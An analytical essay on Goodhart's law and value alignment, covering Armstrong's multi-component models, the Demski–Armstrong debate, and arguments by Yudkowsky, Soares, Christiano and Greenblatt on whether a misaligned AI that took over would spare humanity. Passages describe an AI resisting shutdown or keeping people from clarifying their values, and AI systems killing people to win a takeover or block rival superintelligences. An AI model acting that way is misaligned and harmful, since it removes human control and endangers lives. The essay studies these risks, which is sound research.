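For large moves, rare but enormous errors matter more. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are, and that a long tail of these discrepancies favours the strong form.

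A missing steep loss can create such a tail. Suppose A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the options, and the objective omits a loss of 1/A. For one option in a thousand, the missing loss is more than 1,000. If the missing loss is instead the natural logarithm of 1/A, it is more than 6.9 for those same options.

Earlier formal work assumed that the goal and the discrepancy vary independently, which is false here because both depend on A. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that when large values of both are rare enough, the dependence doesn't change the kind of effect over-optimising has. They also give an example in which only the discrepancy has a long tail and over-optimising does harm.

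### Which errors get worse as values get steeper

The example of A and B shows how steepness affects each of the three errors. Suppose again that the true weights are equal, and let the true value have any shape in the power family. The table gives the fraction of the budget that a perfect agent would need to leave people as well off as each flawed agent does with all of it. The underweighting agent has the right shape but gives A a weight of 0.1. The other column applies to an agent that omits A. If B is even slightly cheaper to provide, it also applies to an agent that gives A its full weight of one half but assumes linear returns.

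| True value | Underweighting, right shape | Omission, or right weight with linear returns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Square root (p = 0.5) | 61% | 50% |
| Logarithmic (p = 0) | 60% | 0 |
| p = −1 | 75% | 0 |
| p = −3 | 87% | 0 |
| Pure minimum | 100% | 0 |

Steeper losses make omission and the wrong shape more damaging, because the agent gives A nothing in every row and people mind more and more. As steepness increases, the damage from underweighting first grows and then shrinks. With linear returns, the agent gives A nothing, but people don't mind because B is a perfect substitute. With mildly diminishing returns, they mind a good deal and the agent still gives A very little. The damage is greatest between the square root and the logarithm, at a p of about 0.3, where the fraction is 57%. Beyond that point, the agent raises A's share by enough, as steepness increases,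 to outweigh the greater harm of a shortage.

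## Unknown values: when a probability acts as a weight

An agent may also give a component too little weight because it isn't sure that people care about it. Suppose the agent knows that people care about B and assigns a probability p to their caring about A. If A would lose L in worth, the expected loss is pL, and the agent accepts it whenever B gains more than pL. At a probability of 0.1, A has a tenth of B's influence, just as it would with weights of 1/11 for A and 10/11 for B. The agent is sure to refuse the loss only if L is more than ten times the most B could gain.

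Unlike a fixed weight, a probability can change with evidence. But an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem never raises a probability of exactly zero, so ruling out a component has the same effect as omitting it from the objective, and later evidence cannot correct the mistake.

### Armstrong's 1,005 components

In Armstrong's model with stiff variables, from *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent knows that people care about more things than it can identify. The model has 1,005 components, all starting at 0. The agent knows which five of them people certainly care about. It also knows that people care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100, so each of the 1,000 has a 0.1 probability of being one that people care about. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and spending s on a component raises it to √s.

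If the agent maximises the average of the five known components, it spends 200 on each and raises each one to about 14. The candidates get nothing, although they include 100 of the 105 things people care about.

Armstrong then has the agent maximise the expected average of all 105. A known component now counts in full and a candidate counts for a tenth as much. Since the next small unit of spending on a component at level k adds 1/(2k), the marginal rule puts each candidate at a tenth of the level of a known component. The budget gives

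5k² + 1,000(k/10)² = 15k² = 1,000,

where k is the level of a known component. So k is about 8.2, and each candidate reaches 0.82. The five known components still take a third of the budget.

His last objective is the expected level of whichever of the 105 is lowest. Extra spending on the known five doesn't raise that minimum. Abandoning one candidate would free only a thousandth of the budget, with a 10% risk that the minimum falls to zero. The agent therefore treats all 1,005 alike, and each ends at a level just below 1.

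| Objective | Each known component | Each candidate | Average of the 105 | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known five | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(Armstrong's graph puts the expected average between 0.12 and 0.13, which fits dividing the total by 1,005 instead of 105.)

Most of the improvement comes from including the candidates at all. Switching from the average to the minimum raises the lowest component from 0.82 to 1 but cuts each of the five known ones from 8.2 to 1, which few people would consider a good trade. The case for the minimum depends on components that take a lot of resources to raise.

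### Components that are costly to raise

Armstrong makes between 1 and 99 of the candidates stiff, so that at least one of the 100 that matter is an ordinary component. He says a stiff component needs 40 times the investment, which would make its level √(s/40). But his results fit a level of √s/40, under which it needs 1,600 times the investment, and the difference affects what the agent does.

Let m be the number of stiff components and q the chance that people care about none of them. The agent raises the ordinary components to a level y and the stiff ones to z, which is no higher than y. The lowest component that matters is then at y with probability q and at z otherwise, so the agent maximises qy + (1 − q)z. If a stiff component needs C times the spending, the agent keeps z below y as long as

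(1 − q)/q < Cm/(1,005 − m).

With one stiff component, q is 0.9 and the left side is 0.11. If C is 40, the right side is 0.04, so the agent treats every component equally, however many are stiff. If C is 1,600, the right side is 1.6 and the stiff component lags. Each extra stiff component cuts q by roughly a tenth, so the left side grows much faster than the right and overtakes it at 39 components. Because Armstrong reports a switch at about 40, the next table and the later figures for stiff components use √s/40.

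| Stiff components | Chance that at least one matters | Ordinary level | Stiff level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 39 | 98% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 99 | almost 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the row with 39 stiff components, each one still has a probability of only 0.1 of mattering. The agent protects them because a minimum pools these small probabilities, so neglecting the whole group would almost certainly ruin something that matters. An expected average doesn't pool them, and with that objective the agent leaves each stiff component at about 0.0005 whether there is one or 99.

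Armstrong finds the behaviour under the minimum much closer to what people would want. He adds that a soft minimum, a smooth function that depends mostly on the lowest component, would let the agent make less cautious trade-offs. Some relaxation of the minimum seems necessary, because 39 stiff components pull all the others down to an eighth of the level they could otherwise reach.

### Conditions for maximising safely

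Armstrong later set out more general conditions in *When Goodharting is optimal*. He thinks people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if:

- the agent maximises the probability-weighted sum of the candidate reward functions, and not just the likeliest one;
- an ideal function is among the candidates, and nothing unfairly lowers its probability;
- all the candidates are on a common scale;
- the learning process takes account of any diminishing returns in the ideal function.

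Armstrong expects the condition about the ideal function's presence and probability to be the hardest to meet. The common scale deals with the separate problem that some candidates are easier to satisfy than others. With many candidates, the agent will put its effort into those that are easy to satisfy and not too unlikely. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

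A common scale is not enough when some components are stiff. With the whole budget, an ordinary component could reach 31.6 and a stiff one only 0.79. If range normalisation counts each maximum as 1, an agent that maximises the expected average gives a stiff candidate as much of the budget as any other, instead of 1/1,600 as much. Yet the stiff candidate's level rises only to 0.02. If people find life unbearable with that little of it, the agent also needs information about the shape of the loss.

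In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong works out how to include the shape. He sorts uncertain components into those whose value is roughly proportional to their level, those that may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that may be disastrous below some point. Suppose that one in ten of the possibly necessary components is necessary, and that without it the proportional goods are worthless. Losing one candidate then multiplies the expected worth of those goods by 0.9, so the agent accepts the loss only if the goods rise by more than 11%.

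He argues that an agent needs to be precise about the categories but not about these proportions. If it classifies a necessary component as merely proportional, it may trade the component away for a small gain. This agrees with the earlier finding that the wrong shape can do more harm than the wrong weight, but the agent can't be too imprecise about the proportions either. If it thinks that only one candidate in a thousand is necessary, it will give up a truly necessary one for a gain of just over 0.1%.

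The same post compares this weighted average with a hard minimum over all the candidate functions. Suppose only one of a trillion trillion components is necessary. An agent that maximises the minimum refuses to lose any of them, whatever it could gain. If one is already lost, the agent will sacrifice almost unlimited amounts of everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong concludes that any good argument for a minimum is information about trade-offs, which designers can build into the average.

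### A robot among unlabelled objects

The agent with 1,005 components starts out knowing that one candidate in ten matters. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) suggests how an agent might learn such a figure. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point for every turn it takes. If that is its whole objective, it runs over a baby on the way. If its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over babies, it steers round the baby and crushes some vases. If they added a penalty for vases too, the same problem would arise with the next thing they hadn't mentioned.

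Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as an example of the things it shouldn't crush. In his next grid, the robot meets six types of object that nobody has labelled. It generalises from labelled objects and estimates that people value about one type in six, at a tenth as much as a baby. Crushing an unlabelled object therefore has an expected penalty of 10/6, or about 1.7, which justifies a detour of one turn but not of two. The robot's best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of about −12.3.

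People are likely to set the proportion too low, because they notice what they value more easily after losing it than before. In Armstrong's story, they begin with one in twelve and move to one in nine after the robot has crushed too many things. After repeated reminders that they underestimate, they move to one in six and stop there, although their reactions in hindsight imply one in three. The robot can learn from this pattern and adopt one in three by itself. An object is then worth a detour of up to 3.3 turns, and the robot takes a longer route that crushes only one object.

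A single unknown proportion is an easy case. Armstrong points out that some objects may be valuable only in pairs, and that people may want just one object of a given type to survive. To handle such cases, the robot needs a model rich enough to express preferences nobody has put into words. Armstrong allows that some human uncertainty may not fit into any such model. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI alignment, asked in the comments what happens if people tell an AI system they are certain that a kind of computation has no value, when it is in fact terrible. Armstrong admitted that this part of the proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped.

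### Does a mixture of wrong objectives help?

Demski replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), and their exchange contains the one-half threshold and the argument that steep losses lower it. Demski considers an agent that maximises a mixture of candidate utility functions, each weighted by its probability. If every candidate is a slightly wrong proxy, their average is one too, and he sees no reason to expect the average to survive strong optimisation when the candidates don't. The mixture encourages the agent to hedge, but only weakly, so the agent will still do something terrible by one candidate's standards if it is moderately good by the standards of many others.

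Even if the mixture includes the true function, that function's weight only sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, and reserves no resources for it. Demski therefore says that the weight must be above one half "to guarantee any consideration". He imagines an agent that gives 50% probability to a paperclip-maximising function and 50% to a staple-maximising one. The agent will look for an object that counts as both. But if the smallest such hybrid needs more than twice the material of a plain paperclip or staple, the agent does better to make only paperclips or only staples.

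Armstrong answered that the one-half figure is correct only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If the function has steep losses when a key variable disappears, he expects the agent's choices to limit those losses. He later explained that "resources" was shorthand. He thinks the ideal utility function resembles a soft minimum of some features of the world. When nobody knows which features, he thinks the best approximation is a soft minimum of all the features, with different weights.

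A mixture that contains the true function also contains its steepness. But, as before, the scale must not cancel that steepness, and the other candidates must gain much less from the loss than the true function loses. Demski agreed that more assumptions were necessary, but was reluctant to make assumptions about resources. He preferred to start from the fact that the likely candidates are all attempts to explain the same evidence about people, so they should agree on a lot. That would make it somewhat hard to satisfy most of them while entirely failing one, though he did not think this was quite enough.

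Demski also mentioned the product objective from the previous section as an alternative, since under it the agent never drives one candidate to zero to benefit the others. He suspected that it had problems of its own. One is that it protects every candidate with a positive weight, including absurd ones.

Another participant thought that an uncertain agent would ask people before carrying out a plan, since it has good reason to check if even one plausible candidate gives the plan a very low score. Demski replied that questions have diminishing returns, and that the agent may end up with several candidates that no available evidence can separate. It will then optimise the remaining mixture as hard as it can. Those candidates mostly give similar scores to plans like the ones people have already judged, but their scores for strange plans differ widely. A thorough search may therefore find a strange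 plan that most of them score extremely highly, and those scores will outweigh the very low score from the remaining candidate.

All this assumes *realisability*, which means that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is correct. Demski doubts that any single function captures human preferences, let alone one that the agent can represent. Armstrong responds by defining the target as the output of a process that constructs preferences from observations of people. This puts the correct function in the set by definition, but the set must then be enormous. The participant who recommended asking questions proposed a weaker condition, that every outcome people would veto must be unacceptable under at least one candidate function. That candidate would still need enough weight, or a steep enough loss, for the agent to avoid the outcome.

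Demski puts more hope in *calibrated learning*, in which an agent corrects estimates that have proved systematically too high or too low. Suppose that plans with scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. The agent lowers its estimates for those plans, and a plan with a score of 0.989 may now rank first. But the agent needs experience of similar mistakes to make this correction, and it has little experience of extreme plans.

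### Spending on values that nobody holds

An agent that protects everything people might value will use many resources on things they don't value. Wei Dai asked Armstrong whether the agent's uncertainty would ever end. If it didn't, Dai said, the agent would keep using resources this way, and the value forgone could be astronomical.

If none of the 1,005 components is stiff, an agent that maximises the expected minimum spends 90% of its budget on the 900 candidates that nobody cares about. If it knew which 105 components mattered, it could raise each of them to 3.1 instead of 1. If 39 components are stiff, it spends 98% of its budget on those 39, though on average people care about only four of them.

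Armstrong accepts that the uncertainty would never go away completely. He thinks much of it is vagueness in human concepts, which would remain even if the agent knew everything about the universe and human brains. He defends the waste as a known loss that people might choose to accept over the likely disaster of maximising the wrong thing. He also believes that human values have diminishing returns to resources, which would make the waste less serious. How much less depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If the worth of what people get is the square root of their budget, losing 90% of the budget reduces that worth by about two thirds. If worth is instead the base-10 logarithm of a budget of 10^50 units, the same loss reduces it by only 2%.

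Wei Dai also worried that an agent with a vague objective would have a reason to stop people from working out what they really value. Once they did, their values would diverge from its own, and they would want to change it or shut it down. Diminishing returns do not address this problem. People would need to keep the ability to switch the agent off, and he thought its safety would then depend mostly on that ability, not on the vague objective. Armstrong said that he was also studying ways to construct people's actual values, and that people could later choose whichever approach looked most promising. But they would not have that choice if the agent resisted shutdown.

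### Missing components and unknown signs

Nobody can give an agent a complete list of the things people might care about. A 1,006th component that is not on Armstrong's list gets nothing under any of his three objectives.

Armstrong concedes in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that the Goodhart problem always remains when key variables are missing. He would like agents to add variables as their knowledge and power grow. In the earlier post, he suggested that they could find them by studying human minds.

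A component on the list can still drop out of the calculation if the agent doesn't know whether people want more of it or less. *All I know is Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's posts from 2019, gives the general argument. Let V be the proxy and W the difference between the true value and the proxy. If the agent considers W and −W equally likely in every case, they cancel in the expected value, and the agent maximises V as if it had no doubts. The agent can therefore, in effect, give zero weight to a component that people care about intensely.

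Armstrong thinks that people usually know enough to break this symmetry. In his example of a nail factory, the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal and the true value is the number of nails. The mirror image of the true value is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would propose as a goal. More generally, if people know that maximising the proxy would leave them worse off than some default policy, then W must fall by more than V rises relative to that default, and the agent can discard every candidate for which this is false. A commenter objected that this knowledge counts against only one policy. The agent can look for another that scores almost as well on the proxy, and without knowing more about W, it has little reason to expect that policy to be harmful too.

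A steep loss can also break the symmetry. Suppose moving a component the right way gains 1, moving it the wrong way loses 10, and the agent thinks each direction is equally likely to be right. The move has an expected value of −4.5, so the agent leaves the component alone unless the move gains more than 4.5 elsewhere. To keep a variable within a safe range, the 2021 post similarly treats both ends of the range as limits that may be disastrous to cross. Both methods favour the present level, which helps people only if that level is tolerable.

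One commenter on *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* thought computation was the fatal problem, because people care about too many variables for any agent to consider them all. The 1,005-component model allows more than 10^139 sets of 100 candidates that might matter, but its symmetry reduces the agent's problem to choosing two or three levels. Even without that symmetry, the expected minimum is easy to calculate if each candidate matters independently. The agent ranks the candidates by level and works upwards, multiplying the lower candidates' separate probabilities of not mattering to get the probability that none of them matters. The calculation becomes hard when the probabilities depend on one another, or when raising one component lowers another. Armstrong replied to a different commenter that the fixed budget captures some of the interaction between components, but that his model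 does not deal with adversaries or with values that change over time.

An adversary would undermine the use of probabilities as weights. A commenter on the 2021 post describes a driver who must cross ground where an opponent has hidden a known number of landmines. The driver can't assume that every spot is equally likely to be mined, because the opponent will have picked the spots where mines do the most damage. Similarly, if an opponent could decide which 100 candidates matter after seeing how the agent had spent its budget, it would always include a neglected one. The agent would then have to treat even a single stiff component as certain to matter, and the level of all the others would fall from 0.99 to 0.62.

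## Whether a small weight saves a minimum or most of the value

An agent that prevents a component of value from collapsing may provide only the minimum needed to do so. For example, an AI system might keep people alive on one planet and use the rest of the universe for something they would find worthless. Whether this saves most of the value depends on how much of the value comes from providing more than that minimum.

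### A cliff followed by a slope

Suppose A and B share a budget of 1, and B's worth equals its share. A's worth has a steep part and a linear part. The first 1% of the budget secures 0.1 of A's worth, and the other 0.9 builds up evenly as spending rises from nothing to the whole budget:

A = 0.1 × min(x/0.01, 1) + 0.9x.

The agent gives A a weight of 0.1. Within the first 1%, each unit spent on A raises A's worth by 10.9, which adds 1.09 to the agent's score. A unit spent on B adds only 0.9, so the agent spends on A. After that, a unit spent on A adds only 0.09, so the agent puts everything else into B. A ends at 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its maximum, which is all of the steep part and 1% of the linear part.

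A somewhat larger weight would not help, because A stays at 0.109 for any weight between about 0.084 and 0.526. The agent provides the first 1% above the lower threshold and provides more only above the higher one. The steep loss greatly reduces the lower threshold, but gains in the linear part still require A to have roughly half of the total weight.

If the steep part holds 0.9 of A's worth and the linear part 0.1, the agent still spends 1%, but A ends at 0.901. The agent's spending alone therefore doesn't show whether it saved about a tenth of the value or about nine tenths.

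How much of A a small weight saves also depends on the returns to B. Suppose A is as it was originally, but B gets 0.99 of its worth from the first 1% of the budget spent on it and the remaining 0.01 evenly across the whole budget. With A's weight still at 0.1, the agent now gives 1% of the budget to B and 99% to A, and both end at about 0.99 of their maximum. A small weight can therefore secure nearly all of a value if a small share of the budget almost satisfies the agent's main goal.

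### What abundance changes

People need about the same amount of food and air however large the universe is. If A needs r units out of a budget of R, sparing A takes a share c = r/R from B. If A's collapse causes a loss of L = 1, the threshold weight c/(c + L) becomes r/(R + r). When r is 1 unit, the threshold is about 0.09 for a budget of 10 units, 0.001 for a thousand and a billionth for a billion.

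This calculation puts B's total on a scale from 0 to 1, so each paperclip counts for less as the possible number of paperclips grows. If an agent instead gives every paperclip the same fixed value and would kill someone for a thousand paperclips in a small universe, it would also do so in a large one. Abundance lowers the threshold only for an agent that values A at some fraction of everything it could have.

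Abundance does not help a component with a weight of zero. Yudkowsky makes this point in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He is answering people who expect superintelligent systems to leave Earth alone because the Solar System has so much else to offer. A system that surrounded the Sun with a shell to collect its energy would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy by leaving a hole for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", but Yudkowsky says that whether he would spend it depends almost entirely on that condition and very little on his fortune.

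He adds that even someone who spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random would be very unlikely to pay for any particular one. Arnault's money would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible things to buy. So an agent with many small concerns could be generous overall and still give nothing to people.

Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight. To do so, they would have to use it to make something the AI wants more cheaply than the AI could make it by other means. Horses could still do useful work after cars spread, but that work did not necessarily pay for their hay. But an AI that did care about people would need little of the Solar System's energy to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

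### Is the weight zero?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers an AI with no concern for people. Such an AI can take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's, as long as they yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. It also has a reason to remove people, because they might build a second superintelligence that could compete with it. Since the AI's objective omits people's welfare entirely, any gain in what it does value is enough to justify sacrificing them.

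Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares had left out the decisive question. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and says that most societies would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

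Christiano developed this argument in his comments on another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He defines kindness as caring about what existing weak agents want, and measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth. People are the only known intelligent minds, so anyone confident that AI systems will spend less than a trillionth expects them to be a million times less kind than people. He also argues that people evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, whereas AI systems learn to imitate people and are rewarded for treating them well.

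Christiano argues partly that messy preferences offer many chances for a little kindness to appear. How much this helps depends on how independent the preferences are. If a mind had a trillion independent preferences, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind preference would be about 63%. If the preferences were perfectly correlated, it would be one in a trillion. Christiano accepts that correlation matters, but nobody in the discussion has a measurement of it.

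In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten contingent causes, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others, and argues that a different process is unlikely to reproduce them. Christiano instead concludes that if ten separate causes each add some kindness, other minds will probably have different causes that also add some. He finds another counterargument more convincing, which is that evolution shaped people while they were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become smarter. Enough training in situations where kindness is a serious disadvantage would eventually remove it, though he doubts that ordinary training creates such situations.

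Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, once it is very capable and has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. But in the second discussion he grants that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", people alive now would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. His doubts are mostly about whether an AI would satisfy those preferences in that way.

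### Does the weight attach to what people want?

Soares expects that most ways of caring about weak agents would not keep people alive and recognisable. An AI might respect preferences by granting wishes, and only the most careful people might survive theirs. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. Soares doubts that even people have the kindness Christiano describes. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship.

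His general point is that a tiny share of resources can fail to reach a component because something very similar scores slightly higher. For example, suppose an agent cares about "something like people" and scores the present population at 1 and a redesigned population at 1.1 for the same resources. The agent will replace the present population if it gives this component any positive weight. A steep penalty for losing "something like people" makes no difference, because the agent's measure of that component goes up. A larger weight only strengthens the agent's reason to make the change.

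Christiano thinks this misdescribes how people help others. If the recipients hated the proposed help, most people would try something else. Someone can respect another creature's independence and current wishes without first working out what it would want after long reflection, and that respect would be enough to keep them from killing it. Another participant added that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species could leave it alone.

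Soares replied that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers who could commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people and alter them to suit itself, rather than kill them.

A further objection is that concern for existing agents may not survive an AI's own reflection. One participant expected an AI to prefer some idealised version of people, which most of us might not recognise as human. Another said his own concern for chickens is limited. He hates factory farming and would spend a large part of his resources to end it, but he would not mind a future with no chickens. He gives substantial weight to how chickens live and almost none to whether any exist. Christiano does not believe people would discard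 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for longer.

The sign of the weight matters too. A participant in the same discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness might not also have a trillionth of the human enjoyment of having power over others or seeing an enemy suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI could well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and said he was only disputing complete indifference. But when an AI needs almost no resources to change people's fate, it can act on a tiny amount of cruelty as easily as on a tiny amount of kindness.

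### Is sparing people cheap?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate of how much AI systems would lose by keeping people alive. He supposes that the systems have taken over and want to expand their industry as fast as possible, which would destroy the human habitat as a by-product. The main drawback of keeping people alive would be a delay, probably of less than a month and very probably of less than a year. He thinks the systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

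The forms of sparing that use the fewest resources may not be what people have in mind. Preserving Earth's environment takes more than keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of resources. Greenblatt counts this as death if the people concerned would object to it on reflection.

Unlike a need for food or sunlight, a delay makes an AI lose a fraction of all the resources it could use, however large the total. One of Greenblatt's readers imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person killed and gains 1,000 from using a star for its own purposes. The lives of eight billion people are then worth 8 million stars to it. If it could reach 10²¹ stars, a delay that lost it a billionth of them would lose it 10¹² stars, about 125,000 times as much as it thinks everyone's lives are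 worth. It would spare people only if it had to give up less than 8 parts in 10¹⁵ of the stars. If an AI values each life and each star at a fixed amount, people are less safe when it can reach more stars, because it loses more by delaying.

Greenblatt lists other cases in which a small concern is not enough. An impatient AI may care a great deal about a month's delay. If it values each year 10% less than the one before, the delay loses it about 0.9% of its total value, so the threshold weight is millions of times higher than a billionth. Several AI systems might also race for resources, unable to agree on a limit. If a month's delay would lose one of them half of what it could win, and people's survival is worth as much as the whole prize before weighting, the threshold is one third. Finally, an AI might care slightly about people but never act on it. People and organisations rarely pursue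 very small priorities well when these are unrelated to their other work.

Industrial expansion is one danger, but Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems, where a few days' advantage could decide who gets most of the resources. An AI that was not yet very strong might also kill people to win the takeover or to keep them from threatening it. One commenter argued that a secure AI would need few resources to guard people, since several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with human bodies. This may be true after a takeover, but during one the AI may not yet have such guards.

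Greenblatt describes his probabilities as rough and speculative. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them for it, including aliens they might meet and agents elsewhere with whom they could cooperate without any contact. He thinks there is about a 20% chance of circumstances in which a small motivation fails. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AI systems that actively want to kill people, he estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die.

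The reader who gave the example of the stars put the probability of the small motivation at only 10 to 15%. With Greenblatt's 20% chance of failure, the probability that the motivation exists and is enough is 68% on his figure and about 10% on the reader's. If sparing people were certain to take few enough resources, those probabilities would rise only to 85% and about 12%. So they disagree mainly about whether the AI would have a reason to spare people, and much less about the resources it would take.

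### When a small share is enough

An AI may give up far more by sparing people than people receive. A delay might lose it the use of a trillion stars and leave people with one. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares allows that people might get a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but says this matters little compared with making the whole reachable universe wonderful. Another commenter replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares doubts that people would still say so on reflection. They disagree about the shape of the true value, and no fact about the AI could settle that disagreement.

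Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine this shape in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. They ask how wide a range of possible futures would count as very good. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) measures futures against a "best feasible future", one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. A future is "mostly great" if it achieves at least half of that value, and "near-best" if it achieves at least 90%.

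Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many factors, so that a low score on any one can lose most of the value. If five factors each score 0.8, the product is 0.33, too low for even a mostly great future. If four score 1 and the fifth scores 0.01, the average is still 0.8 but the product is 0.01. A near-best future needs about 0.98 on each of the five. This is close to Yudkowsky's original thesis, except that a factor can score low without having been omitted. People who kept a share of the universe could lose most of that share's value by getting one factor wrong.

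Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome?*, a summary of the essay, calls a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures comes close to the best, and "fussy" if few do. The essay's other argument compares moral views by how much the achievable value depends on the total resources available. If value is linear in resources, a future that wastes nearly all of them loses nearly all of the achievable value. If value has an upper limit, a small share of the resources may be enough to come close to it, but only if the limit is low enough.

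The next table shows how low. It assumes that 10²¹ stars are reachable and that R stars, used well, have a value of R/(R + K), where K is the number of stars needed for half of the maximum value.

| Shape of the true value | One star | A billionth of the stars | 1% of the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |
| Bounded, K = 10¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| Bounded, K = 1,000 | 0.001 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
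| Bounded, K = 0.001 | 0.999 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

In the last row, an AI that left people the Solar System would preserve nearly all the value. In the third row, it would preserve only a thousandth of it, and people would need many more stars for a mostly great future. In the first row, the AI's small concern for people would make almost no difference to the total, and the outcome would be nearly as bad as in Carlsmith's broader version of fragility.

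Moorhouse and MacAskill find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible easygoing view, and they think most plausible views are fussy. But a participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow. The present world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible. People in such a world could be happy without ever noticing what they had missed.

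The two views can lead to opposite choices. Suppose people can choose between a guaranteed billionth of the stars and a 1% chance of getting all of them, with nothing if they lose. On the linear view, the gamble is worth ten million times as much as the guaranteed share. With K at 1,000, the guaranteed share is worth about a hundred times as much as the gamble. Someone who gives the views equal credence and sets each view's maximum at 1 should take the guaranteed share, which scores about 0.5 against 0.01. If they instead give the first star the same value on both views, the gamble scores higher, because the difference in value between the options is far larger on the linear view.

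A low limit is still not enough if people also care about what happens elsewhere. Suppose one factor in the product is that the rest of the universe contains no great suffering. A small, happy share then has little worth if the AI fills other galaxies with misery. The problem also arises when values are added rather than multiplied. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for between 4 and 10 times as much as happiness. At 10 times, suffering that takes up one ten-billionth of the universe's resources would cancel the good that people could do with a billionth. An AI that spared people would also have to avoid creating suffering while pursuing its other goals, and a small weight on human survival gives it no reason to do that.

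## What experiments with several objectives have found

Nobody can yet test whether a small concern for people would lead a very powerful AI system to spare them. But researchers have trained simple agents and language models on several objectives at once, and some experiments compare steep penalties with a plain sum of the objectives.

### Broken bottles and open doors

In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) trained agents in four small grid worlds. Each agent gets one reward for performance and an alignment reward for avoiding damage. In two of the worlds, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one on the way if it carries two at a time. A dropped bottle breaks in BreakableBottles, but in UnbreakableBottles the agent can pick it up again. In Sokoban, the quickest way to the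 goal is to push a box into a corner, where it stays for good. In Doors, the quickest route leaves doors open.

The researchers' score deducts 50 points for a bottle left behind, 25 for each wall the box ends up touching and 10 for an open door. The agent's alignment reward deducts only one unit for each. An agent that simply adds its two rewards therefore underweights damage by a factor of 10 to 50 compared with the score.

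Smith and colleagues tried several nonlinear transformations of the rewards before adding them. Their most successful function turns a gain of x into ln(x + 1) and a loss of x into a loss of eˣ − 1, so each additional unit of gain counts for less and each additional unit of loss counts for more. Another method leaves performance linear and squares the loss on alignment. They also tested a threshold rule from earlier work, which first brings alignment up to a set level and then pursues performance. The agents apply all these rules to their estimates of the total future reward from each action. The table gives average scores over 5,000 training episodes, repeated 100 times.

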